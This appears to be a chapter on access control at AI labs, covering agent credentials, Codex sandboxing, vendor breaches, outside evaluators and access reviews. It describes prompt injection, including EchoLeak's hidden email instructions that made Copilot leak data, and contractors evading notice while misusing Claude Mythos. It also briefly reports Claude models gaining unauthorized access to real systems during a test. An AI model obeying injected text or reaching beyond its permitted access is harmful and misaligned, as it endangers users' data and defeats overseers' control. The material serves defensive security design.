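The access rules so far assume that a principal is an employee with a team, a manager and eventually a departure date. But AI agents now write most of the code at leading developers, and some of the people who work on a model or test it are employed elsewhere. Employees' roles are based on personnel records, which don't cover these agents or outside workers. This gap is likely to grow. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company aims to build an automated AI researcher, which would need access to much of its research.

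### Whose permissions an agent uses

The simplest design runs an agent under its user's identity. An agent that Mira starts on her laptop uses her login, so it needs no setup and has exactly the access she has. But it acts much faster than she does, and it reads web pages, error messages and other people's code, any of which may contain text that an attacker wrote to mislead it (prompt injection). The log will also show everything the agent does as Mira's work.

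OpenAI engineer David Wiesen says that before the company's coding agent, Codex, had a sandbox on Windows, users there had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or let Codex run all commands without restrictions.

In a second design, the agent has its own service account. The log then distinguishes the agent from its users, and the lab can shut the agent down without locking anyone out. However, an agent that serves five teams needs the permissions of all five, and anyone who can give it instructions can use those permissions. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions acts for someone with fewer. In the classic example, a compiler had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

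The third design gives the agent its own identity and delegates rights to it for one task at a time. For each task, the agent receives a credential that names both the agent and the user. The credential allows only the permissions that the task needs and the user already holds.

### One task, three sets of permissions

Suppose Mira asks an agent to find out how one layer's activations differ between two checkpoints. Her interpretability and reinforcement learning roles give her six permissions:

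*U* = {search data, read code, write code, run code, run checkpoints, submit jobs}

The invented lab has a template for this kind of task, which lists four:

*T* = {read code, run checkpoints, submit jobs, read held-out tests}

Whoever wrote the template thought that test questions would make good prompts. Mira isn't allowed to read them, so the overlap leaves them out:

*U* ∩ *T* = {read code, run checkpoints, submit jobs}

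A shared service account for the lab's five research teams would need 11 permissions, counting everything that any of those teams can do.

| Design | Permissions | What injected text could make the agent do |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed identity | 6 | Propose a change to the training code in Mira's name |
| Shared service account | 11 | Read the held-out tests or alter the pretraining data |
| Delegated rights | 3 | Run a checkpoint for the wrong purpose or submit wasteful jobs |

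With the shared account, nobody needs to inject anything. Mira could just ask the agent for the tests.

Three permissions are still enough to do some damage, so the lab should narrow them further. It can limit the credential to the two checkpoints, cap its GPU-hours and set it to expire when the task ends, like Mira's own temporary grant.

The lab also has to set *T* before the agent reads anything untrusted. If the agent could write its own list, injected text could make it add everything in *U*. If the agent later needs another permission, it can ask Mira, who can add only permissions she holds. If it starts a second agent, it should be able to pass on only rights it has itself.

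### NIST's unfinished guidance

Official guidance on agent identity still consists mostly of open questions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents that work inside an organization. The project would link each agent to a specific user so that the organization can trace the agent's logged actions to the person who authorized them.

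Several of the standards they list would help build the third design. OAuth issues tokens with limited permissions, SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and SCIM can create and remove identities across many systems at once. They also ask a harder question, which is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Permission templates work for routine tasks, but an agent hunting for a bug may need a file that no template covers. If it has to ask for extra access 30 times in an afternoon, the user will soon approve the requests without reading them.

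The concept paper came out in February and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments and invites more, but it has no finished guide. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" is short for super intelligence.) Agreement may take a while because a standard can favour some companies over others. Technology Policy Institute (2026), reviewing filings to a separate NIST inquiry into agent security, points out that a standard built around one architecture helps the firms whose products already match it.

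### How OpenAI runs its coding agents

As of May 2026, OpenAI's practice was closest to giving an agent a borrowed identity with limits. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) says that Codex logs in through ChatGPT and works only within the company's own ChatGPT workspace. A sandbox limits where it can write files and whether it can use the network. Codex can contact approved sites but not blocked ones, and it needs approval for any others. Administrators set these requirements, and employees can't override them.

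When Codex requests permission to act outside the sandbox, its user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the session. To reduce interruptions, OpenAI also has a second model review these requests. It can approve low-risk actions and riskier ones that the user has sufficiently authorized. On its alignment blog, OpenAI says this reviewer should block actions such as sending data out, exposing secrets or running untrusted code. The reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, although OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted.

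A model can misjudge a request, so review works best when the agent's permissions are already narrow. An action that the agent's credential doesn't allow will fail, even if it looks harmless.

One of OpenAI's published example rules lets Codex run, without approval, Kubernetes commands that list resources, describe them and print logs, because engineers need these commands for debugging. But the command that lists resources can also print stored passwords and keys if the Kubernetes role behind it can read them. The invented lab should give debugging agents a role that can't read stored passwords or keys.

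OpenAI records employees' prompts to Codex, the approvals, the results of each action and the network's decisions to allow or block traffic. When security software on a laptop flags unusual activity, an AI triage agent reads these records to work out what the user and Codex were trying to do, and the security team reviews its analysis. This is a sensible use of an agent, but the triage agent can presumably read many employees' prompts. It too has broad access, so few people should be able to give it instructions.

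### Search tools and compartments

An internal assistant should search only the documents its user may see. The access lists for the lab's six restricted subjects, including safety staff, allow 270 person-subject pairings. If the assistant's service account can read every document and the assistant ignores who is asking, all 400 technical staff can get summaries of restricted files on all six subjects, which brings the total back up to 2,400.

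The search service therefore has to check every search against the asker's rights:

1. It takes the asker's identity from the login, never from the wording of the question.
2. It finds passages that match the question.
3. For each passage, it checks with the system that holds the original whether the asker may open it now.
4. It passes only the permitted passages to the model and logs which ones they were.

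Checking permissions before the model reads any material is much stronger than telling it to leave restricted material out of its answer, since a clever question may get it to reveal what it has read. If the service copies permissions only once a night, someone the lab removes from a compartment at nine in the morning can keep searching it all day. A search for a codename can also confirm that the name is real if it returns a notice that three results are hidden.

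An agent's output also needs a label. Under the lab's rule for files, the output takes the highest label of anything the agent has read. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code so that it could review one of the company's risk reports. Under the lab's rule, such a review would go only to people cleared for everything the model had read, until someone with authority lowered the label. This is inconvenient, because an agent that opens one restricted file can no longer post to an open channel.

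Checking a user's access rights doesn't stop prompt injection. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When Copilot processed the email, it could leak the employee's private data to an outside server. The employee was entitled to see that data, so checking the employee's access rights would not have prevented the leak. Limits on where Copilot could send data would have been more useful.

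### The searches in the Alfozan case

An ordinary employee may also be able to learn a lot from documents that seem harmless. US prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from July 2025 until his arrest in October 2026, hid a recorder in an executive conference room and learned from such documents both before and after doing so. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, and has pleaded not guilty.

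According to the complaint, Alfozan used an internal productivity tool to look up building addresses, conference room capacities, meeting calendars and the places that executives and outside partners used (News, *Former OpenAI engineer booked flight to Saudi Arabia before arrest in*, 2026). NDTV reports that a court filing alleges he also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers.

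Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on the Financial Times, identifies the tool as Codex. According to the article, prosecutors say he repeatedly asked Codex about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. After ministry officials visited on 9 September, he allegedly looked for internal discussion of the meeting, including Slack messages.

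Prosecutors also say a member of the Saudi royal family had been urging him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyers say the government has shown no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. As of mid-October, prosecutors had not charged him with espionage or trade-secret theft.

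If the allegations are true, checking access rights on each search might not have made a difference. Many employees have a good reason to look up a room or a colleague's calendar, but an agent can gather dozens of such details in minutes and combine them into something sensitive. Booth and colleagues ask how an organization should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the agent's user may see it, but nobody has a general answer yet.

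The lab can at least restrict travel plans and visitor lists to the people who organize them. It can also alert the security team when someone repeatedly asks about one executive's movements, although most of these alerts will be about people arranging meetings. Prosecutors described Alfozan's alleged queries, so records of them evidently existed. But a routine check of the room turned up the recorder, according to Antena 3.

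### What data vendors hold

Contractors often work for another company, which has its own administrators and software and can make its own mistakes. Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed a data breach at the start of April 2026. The attackers got in through a compromised update to LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting software to AI models, and Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

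The Next Web (2026) puts the stolen data at about 4 TB, based on court filings and the hackers' claims. The data included 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and roughly 3 TB of video interviews and identity documents.

The personal data was the largest part, but a vendor like Mercor may also hold a developer's instructions to its experts, sample answers and grading criteria. Together these show what the developer is trying to teach its next model and how. A method that only eight people at the invented lab may discuss could be stored on a vendor's server, where the vendor's administrators can read it. The lab should add those administrators to its graph of effective access.

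Contractors' work is safer on the lab's own systems than on a vendor's. Contractors can log in under individual accounts to a segment with no route to the frontier checkpoints, and see one task at a time. If 200 contractors split 20,000 tasks evenly, each sees 100, or half a percent. If the vendor has to store the tasks, the lab can send them in batches and require the vendor to delete finished ones. If the vendor's servers never hold more than two weeks of work, a theft would expose at most 4 percent of a 50-week project.

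Instructions are harder to divide because every contractor needs them. The lab can leave out the reason for a task and give different subjects to different vendors. But contractors who don't know what their answers are for will probably write worse ones.

Vendors can also expose material without any attack. Hurel and colleagues report that a contractor for Anthropic left a folder open to anyone. It contained guidance on which websites to use for fine-tuning the company's models. There was no sign that anyone had misused it.

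### Reaching Claude Mythos through a vendor

Later in April, Anthropic began investigating a report that unauthorized users had accessed Claude Mythos, which it had released only to a small group of companies because hackers could exploit the model's ability to find software flaws. The users had reportedly come in through a vendor's environment, and Anthropic said it had so far detected no breach beyond it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

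According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which draws on Bloomberg, a worker at a contractor used their own access to reach the model, then shared it with others. The group had learned from the Mercor breach what naming formats Anthropic used for earlier models, and it guessed the model's online location from those. It reportedly gave the model only simple jobs, such as making websites, to avoid attracting attention. This appears to be the same episode that Anthropic later described, in which contractors improperly used a key.

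If that account is right, a leak at one vendor helped people misuse access at another. Secret names are poor protection because someone will eventually guess or leak them. The server should check whether the contractor is allowed to use the model and refuse the request if not, even when the name is correct. At the invented lab, each vendor's credentials would work only for the models named in its contract and would expire when the contract does.

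### What outside evaluators need

An outside evaluator tests a developer's model or safety claims and may find things the developer would prefer to keep quiet. The developer therefore has reason to limit the evaluator's access both for security and to prevent such findings.

Hurel and colleagues tried to isolate the security part. They held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, with support from Google, which has an interest in the subject as an AI developer. They describe three levels of access. At the first, evaluators can only send prompts and read answers. At the second, evaluators also get partial information such as log-probabilities, and may be able to fine-tune the model. The third gives them the weights, activations, training data and internal documents.

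Their matrix then rates how much each type of access contributes to each kind of risk. Part of it looks like this:

| Type of access | Model theft | Altering the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
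| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. The matrix is useful because it separates permission to read a model from permission to change it. An evaluator who studies a model's internals rarely needs to alter the developer's own copy, so the lab can refuse permission to change it with little effect on the evaluation.

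At least one blank in the matrix, the rating for read access that outlasts the job, is hard to defend, because Hurel and colleagues conclude that lingering access makes threats worse for every type. Someone who can still read the weights a month after finishing an evaluation is a serious risk, and the lab should rate that cell high.

Recommended controls for outside evaluators include access that expires automatically, a security assessment of the evaluator before access begins, and environments that don't allow exports. Sending evaluators a copy of the weights is much riskier. In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full set of weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

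The evaluator's own systems also need barriers. Anthropic reported three incidents in July 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were running without their cyber safeguards for a test, and a misconfigured third-party evaluation environment had given them internet access.

### METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

Evaluators' access and their freedom to publish have both grown quickly in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. METR could use the model through an interface and see its raw chain of thought, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR published it.

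After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research into its offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The evaluators looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. A statement like this lets readers know whether they are missing something important without revealing the developer's secrets.

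In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* and said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

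METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may then say what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. So far METR is the only evaluator with this much access. At the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, organizations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

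A METR report from November shows that redactions can limit what outside evaluators publish even when their access is generous. METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff, under an arrangement separate from the embedded team. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about the acceleration. Readers therefore lacked some of the numbers they would need to check the conclusion.

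The invented lab could host six evaluators on similar terms. Adding all six to the lists for its six restricted subjects would add 36 person-subject pairings to the existing 270. The total of 306 is still about an eighth of the number without compartments. The evaluators would work on the lab's laptops, run frontier checkpoints through the same interfaces as its researchers, and read test results and incident logs, but they would have no permission to change anything. Staff would also need written rules on what they may tell the evaluators, given how OpenAI's dispute with its three dismissed researchers turned out.

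The head of a project should not be able to end an outside evaluator's access, because evaluators who could be cut off for criticizing a project would have a reason to soften their criticism. The security team needs to be able to suspend a stolen account immediately. For any longer suspension, someone outside the project should have to give the evaluators a written reason, and the evaluators should be free to publish that they lost access.

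## Reviewing access at regular intervals

People often keep access that their current work no longer requires, such as when an outside evaluator finishes a report, a contractor runs out of tasks, or a researcher moves to another project. Expiry dates remove some of these stale grants, and access reviews are needed to find the rest.

NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls written for US federal systems, requires organizations to review users' privileges "to validate the need for such privileges", but lets them choose which users to review and how often, according to the copy in STIG Viewer's *Review of User Privileges*. For administrators and other privileged users, it also requires organizations to revoke access when assignments "are no longer appropriate", according to the copy kept by Open Security Architecture. The High baseline of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud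 services for US government use, requires a review of all users with privileges at least once a year, according to Cloudaware's *AC-6(7) Review of User Privileges (M)(H)*. Neither requirement sets a minimum share of errors that the review must find, so a company could comply by approving all existing access every year.

### One review in six steps

At the invented lab, a useful review would go like this:

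1. Software extracts everyone's effective access, including access through groups and service accounts. Service accounts and AI agents go on the list too, each under a named owner.
2. The system sends each grant to someone who knows the work, usually the holder's team lead. For access to frontier checkpoints, the person responsible for the checkpoint store decides as well, and either can revoke. Nobody reviews their own access.
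3. The reviewer sees what the permission opens, in plain words, with the recorded reason and the date of last use.
4. If nobody answers within two weeks, despite a reminder, the grant lapses.
5. After each removal, the software recalculates the person's effective access to check that the route has gone.
6. The lab records who decided what, when, and on what information, in a log that reviewers and access administrators can't alter.

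The first step has to be automatic. In *An Inverse Approach to Windows' Resource-Based Permission Mechanism for Access Permission Vulnerability* (2023), people using the standard Windows dialog took 14.47 minutes on average to check one user's rights on ten folders. At that speed, checking ten folders for each of the lab's 400 technical staff would take about 96 hours, not counting the time to make decisions.

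The choice of reviewer matters. *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (Kern, 2026), a dissertation, includes a study of a quarterly access review at a large European telecommunications company. A manager there marked two employees' permissions for removal because both had left in the previous month. A system administrator who reviewed four of their other permissions didn't know they had left and approved all four.

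Reviewers at the same company left 4.8 percent of grants undecided. At the lab's scale that could be several hundred grants, all of which would carry over into the next quarter if undecided grants did not lapse automatically. The one exception to automatic lapsing should be service accounts that keep a frontier run going. Cutting off such an account could stop the run, so its undecided grants should go to a named deputy instead.

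It is easy to skip checking that access was actually removed. Taking a data engineer out of the evaluation group doesn't cut off their access if they can still start jobs under the evaluation service account. Regular reviews can also catch access that should have been removed earlier. If Jasmine Wang's account is right, her unwanted access to an OpenAI executive's inbox would have come up in about three quarterly reviews.

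### Why reviewers approve almost everything

Suppose each of the lab's 400 technical staff has 30 grants that need a decision. That makes 12,000 decisions, or 67 hours of work at 20 seconds each. If the ten team leads share the work equally, each makes 1,200 decisions, which takes most of a working day, and few people could stay attentive for that long.

The telecommunications company spread its review over 855 people, so each had an average of about 84 decisions to make. They still kept 93.9 percent of the 71,464 grants and revoked only 1.2 percent.

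Scale is only part of the problem. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* that reviewers risk more by wrongly revoking access than by wrongly approving it. A wrong revocation soon brings a complaint from someone who can't work, and the reviewer alone takes the blame, whereas a wrong approval goes unnoticed and everyone who approved the same grant in earlier reviews shares the responsibility. Many reviewers also don't understand the permissions, which may have uninformative names, and most are managers who regard reviewing as somebody else's job.

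Making approvals take more work doesn't necessarily help. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues about a company that required a written note with each decision, where a reviewer typed question marks into every box.

Grouping decisions is more promising, and the ten specialists interviewed expected it to help with every difficulty they discussed. At the lab, perhaps 24 of a person's 30 grants come from their two roles. The team lead could then confirm two role memberships and six individual grants for each person, which is eight decisions instead of 30, or 3,200 across the lab. Someone also has to check the 50 permissions in each of the 20 roles, which adds 1,000 decisions. The total of 4,200 takes 23 hours instead of 67.

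### Experiments with reviewers

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, concluded from interviews that a reviewer needs to know a person's job, their access rights and the history of those rights. They designed a display called AuthzMap around this information and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. Participants worked more efficiently with AuthzMap in five of seven tasks, but their accuracy improved in only one task and fell in another.

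Baumer and colleagues measured accuracy more closely by asking 102 students, mostly of business informatics and IT security, to act as the manager of a fictitious marketing department. Each student got a one-page description of the department's three teams and reviewed 160 access grants, half of which were excessive. The software preset every answer to "accept" for a third of the students and to "reject" for another third, and the rest had no preset.

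| Preset answer | Average time | Grants kept | Excessive share of the grants kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 51.8% | 22.9% |

Judging by the averages for all students, they caught about three-quarters of the excessive grants and wrongly removed about one in nine of the justified ones. Students revoked more grants when "reject" was preset, but their decisions were no better, and the differences in accuracy between the groups were small enough to be chance. Both presets saved time. The lab's rule that unanswered grants lapse differs from a "reject" preset because it applies only when nobody has made a decision.

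More accurate presets would have helped somewhat. When Baumer and colleagues regrouped the decisions to simulate a system whose presets were always right, 17.8 percent of the grants kept were still excessive, compared with 23.8 percent when the presets were always wrong. The students evidently relied partly on their own judgment, which limits both the benefit of a good recommendation and the harm of a bad one.

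The students took about eight seconds per decision on average. Slower students were not reliably more accurate, but the six who finished within six minutes did badly. Baumer and colleagues measured accuracy by averaging the share of needed permissions that people had and the share of unneeded permissions that they lacked. The score was 87.2 percent before the review. Afterwards it was 91.2 percent for all students but only 77.1 percent for those six, who on average left the department's access worse than they found it. Six people are a small sample, but the lab could reasonably ask a second person to check any review done at two seconds a decision.

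The students also judged their own performance fairly well, so it would be worth asking reviewers how confident they were.

Real reviewers probably do worse than these students, because they rarely have a one-page guide that settles every case and they have to take access away from colleagues. The results call for some caution because two of the four researchers, including Kern, worked for Nexis, which sells the review software they used. However, the researchers published their data and reported that the presets did not improve accuracy.

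Software can look for bad approvals after a review. In the telecommunications study, Kern and three colleagues trained a model on each reviewer's past decisions and had all the other reviewers' models vote on each approval. The first version approved almost everything because nearly all the decisions in its training data were approvals. The researchers then gave more weight to models trained on decisions about similar grants. The new version flagged 33 of the 34,744 approvals for one large application, and the company's experts confirmed that 30 were mistakes. The researchers had set it to flag only the most suspicious cases, so the result doesn't show how many mistakes it missed.

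### How many stale grants remain

Reviewing access more often or more carefully reduces the number of stale grants, and a simple model can compare the two approaches. Suppose *L* grants go stale each month, reviews take place every *T* months, and each review catches a share *p* of the grants that are stale at the time.

Call the number of stale grants just before a review *B*. The review leaves (1 − *p*)*B*, and another *LT* go stale before the next one. Once the system has settled down, these add up to *B* again:

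(1 − *p*)*B* + *LT* = *B*, so *B* = *LT*/*p*

Just after a review, the number is *LT*/*p* − *LT*. It rises steadily from there to *LT*/*p*, so the average is halfway between them:

average = *L* × *T* × (1/*p* − 1/2)

If 40 of the lab's grants go stale each month, the results are:

| Arrangement | Average number of stale grants | Decisions per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review that catches half | 720 | 12,000 |
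| Quarterly review that catches half | 180 | 48,000 |
| Quarterly review that catches 90 percent | 73 | 48,000 |
| Monthly review that catches half | 60 | 144,000 |
| 30-day expiry, with no stale grant renewed | 20 | Up to 144,000 renewals |

The yearly review would meet FedRAMP's minimum frequency but leave the lab with 720 stale grants. With a 30-day expiry, a grant goes stale on average halfway through its term and stays active for another 15 days, which leaves 40 × 0.5 = 20 stale grants.

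Monthly reviews take three times as much work as quarterly ones. The lab could instead spend the same hours on quarterly reviews and give reviewers a minute per decision. If that raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.9, the lab would have 73 stale grants, close to the 60 with monthly reviews. But the students' results give little reason to think that more time alone would raise *p* that much. Better information and fewer decisions seem more likely to help. Monthly reviews could also tire reviewers. If *p* fell to 0.2, the lab would be back at 180 stale grants despite the extra work.

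Staff can also renew access out of habit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a setting in which users had to decide on an AI agent's actions as each one came up. Participants often approved actions that overstepped the agent's task. If the lab's staff renewed half of their stale grants without thinking, a 30-day expiry would leave 60 of them in place, the same number as a monthly review that catches half.

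The model assumes that grants go stale at a constant rate, that removal is immediate, and that every stale grant is equally likely to be caught at every review. The last assumption is the weakest, because a reviewer who didn't understand a permission in March probably won't understand it in June. If reviewers never recognize 10 of the 40 grants that go stale each month, the number of unrecognized stale grants grows by 120 a year, however often the lab holds reviews.

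The value of *p* in real companies is uncertain and may be very low. The ten specialists whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed estimated that 22.8 percent of grants in medium-sized and large organizations are excessive. If that were true of the telecommunications company, about 16,300 of its grants were excessive, and its 887 revocations caught at most 5.4 percent of them. Quarterly reviews with that catch rate would eventually leave the invented lab with about 2,100 stale grants. But the estimate wasn't about this company, which may have had fewer excessive grants because it reviewed them every quarter.

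### Removing what nobody uses

Reviewers can use access logs to find stale grants instead of relying on memory. Pruning by use means comparing the permissions a principal holds with those it has used, and proposing to remove the unused ones.

*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that tightens access policies in Amazon's cloud. It takes an existing policy and a log of requests, for example from the past 90 days, and finds the tightest policy that still allows every logged request and keeps the original structure, so that a person can check the changes. In the paper's example, a policy lets teaching assistants perform any read operation on all of a course's files. The log shows that they only downloaded files from the autumn folder, so the tool restricts them to that. On real policies, the tool cut the number of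 permitted actions by up to 99 percent, and the new policies allowed every request in a test set that the tool had not used.

*Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with RESTRICTER* (Wu, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to attribute rules. If conference reviewers may read every paper but open only those in their own field, RESTRICTER adds a condition that the reviewer's field must match the paper's. In two case studies, it found suitable general conditions for six of eight rules that the researchers had deliberately made too loose, and removed some of the excess access from the other two. The invented lab could use such a tool to find that evaluation staff run only their own projects' checkpoints.

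Software may have the most excess permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined serverless applications, which consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions, while the study's tool estimated that 1,896 were enough. Wildcards, which cover every operation or resource that matches a pattern, greatly increased the excess. In the 52 applications whose developers wrote a separate policy for each function, the tool could remove only 41 percent of permissions. The lab can do the same by giving each kind of job its own service account.

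However, an unused permission may still be needed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the excessive permissions are among the unused ones, but a log alone can't identify them. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that the logged period is representative, which is often false in research. If a safety team compares new models with an old checkpoint once a year, a 90-day log taken at a random time has about a 75 percent chance of missing that use, and the tool would then propose removing the permission. A test set drawn from the same 90 days would not reveal the mistake.

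The log may also be incomplete. According to the consultancy article *Least privilege IAM without blocking your team*, the last-used data in Amazon's cloud never include reads of stored objects, so a researcher who reads a checkpoint every day could appear never to have used that permission. The data also omit use of the permission to pass a role to a service, which resembles the right to start jobs under a service account, and they count failed attempts as use. The lab needs to record checkpoint reads separately before it can remove unused access to checkpoints.

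Nor does use prove need. A thief's downloads make a grant look active, as does a forgotten script that reads the same data every night. The lab therefore has to consider the recorded reason as well:

| Grant | Recorded reason | Last use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer may read evaluation checkpoints | Project that ended in May | May | Revoke |
| Safety researcher may run an old checkpoint | Yearly comparison | Eleven months ago | Revoke, and grant again on request |
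| Backup operator may restore checkpoints | Recovery after a failure | Never | Keep, and test in a drill |
| Service account may read pretraining data | None | Last night | Find the owner and the purpose |

Revoking the safety researcher's access is reasonable even though the researcher will need it again. Getting it back takes about 12 minutes once a year if an approver is on duty, and a thief can't use it in the meantime. The lab can make mistakes easier to correct by suspending an unused grant for 30 days before deleting it, so that its holder can ask for it back without a new application.

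Service accounts need more care because there is no user to request access again if too much is removed, and a yearly job may fail at night with nobody watching. The lab should first apply the tighter policy in a trial mode that records what it would have blocked, and have the account's owner check the list for jobs that rarely run.

### Setting the interval

Many grants go stale because of an event the lab already knows about, such as a project ending or someone changing teams. If such events account for 30 of the 40 grants that go stale each month and the lab removes those immediately, *L* falls to ten. The quarterly review that catches half then leaves 45 stale grants on average instead of 180. This is a bigger improvement than monthly reviews would bring, and it takes much less work. Companies also use scheduled reviews to catch what immediate removal misses. GitLab's *Access Review Procedure*,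 for example, includes a check that people who changed roles have not kept access they no longer need.

Research projects often fade away without officially ending. The lab can give each project an end date at the start and ask the project lead to extend or close the project when that date arrives. Closing the project would then end every access grant that lists it as the reason.

For the scheduled reviews, the lab can choose intervals by sensitivity:

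| Access | Grants | Interval | Events that trigger an earlier review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes to frontier weights, cluster administration, control of permissions | 600 | Monthly | Any change of job, or a security incident |
| Official training code, held-out tests, licensed data, restricted subjects | 3,600 | Quarterly | Project end, team change or a higher sensitivity label |
| Small experiments and public data | 7,800 | Yearly | Team change or departure |

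This takes 29,400 decisions a year, compared with 48,000 for reviewing everything quarterly. If grants at all three levels are equally likely to go stale and each review catches half of the stale ones, the average number of stale grants in the most sensitive group falls from nine to three. The total across all levels rises from 180 to 525, but 468 of those give access only to small experiments and public data. A lab that judged its reviews by the total alone would wrongly prefer to review everything quarterly.

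Write access to any data that feeds a frontier run belongs in the quarterly group, even if the data is public.

A security incident should trigger a review of everyone who could reach the affected systems. Okta's *Security access reviews* describes a commercial product that can start such a review automatically, rank a person's access by how critical it is, and revoke some of it temporarily. The lab should suspend access this way when an engineer's laptop shows signs of intrusion, because a thief could otherwise keep that access for four weeks until the next monthly review.

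When AI agents receive a new credential for each task, each credential would expire before a reviewer looked at it, so the lab should instead review the templates that define what each kind of task may use. The template that wrongly listed the held-out tests did no harm when Mira used it, but an evaluation researcher using it would have given an agent access to tests that its task didn't need.

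## Judging whether the controls work

A developer can finish every access review on time and still have an open route to its weights, because reviewers check recorded grants of access and can miss the unrecorded routes that attackers look for. Auditors, board members and regulators have to find out which controls the developer should have and whether its existing controls would stop an attacker. Published standards and laws help much more with the first question than with the second.

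### Standards for access to weights

For a developer worried about criminals and its own staff, the most usable standard is RAND's set of SL3 controls, published in August 2026. RAND adapted all 262 controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue for federal systems, to counter 31 attack vectors that it considers highly feasible. A developer that already reports against SP 800-53 for government customers can therefore reuse some of its evidence. The catalogue's access-control family includes account management, separation of duties and least privilege.

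RAND's 2024 study sets the limit to check against, which is 20 people able to copy the weights. RAND's general guide to AI security says developers should also encrypt weights and restrict access to them with role-based and privilege-based controls. The invented lab could satisfy an inattentive auditor on all these points by listing the twelve people in its reader role. The auditor should instead ask for the effective count of people who could copy the weights, which was 100, and the graph it came from.

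Nobody certifies that a developer meets SL3. RAND described its 2024 benchmarks as guidelines and said they should not be treated as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. It has since examined how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards, to see what a compliance regime for AI would need. For now, a statement that a company is "at SL3" is an opinion, so the first thing to establish is who made that judgment.

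The SL5 standard is much stricter and much less finished. It comes from a task force at the Institute for Security and Technology, whose page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and will probably still do so when AI can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues released version 0.1 in March 2026 as a preliminary draft. They covered only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so an auditor can't yet judge a whole security programme by it. On access, though, it is specific enough to compare with the invented lab:

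| Subject | SL5 draft | Invented lab |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to any outside network; weights in a further isolated "weight enclave" inside one building | A frontier segment with limited outbound traffic |
| Code that touches the weights | Tested and signed in advance; no interactive coding | Signed training code, but remote sessions for debugging |
| Approval | Two people, at least one of them a specially vetted custodian | A second person from another team |
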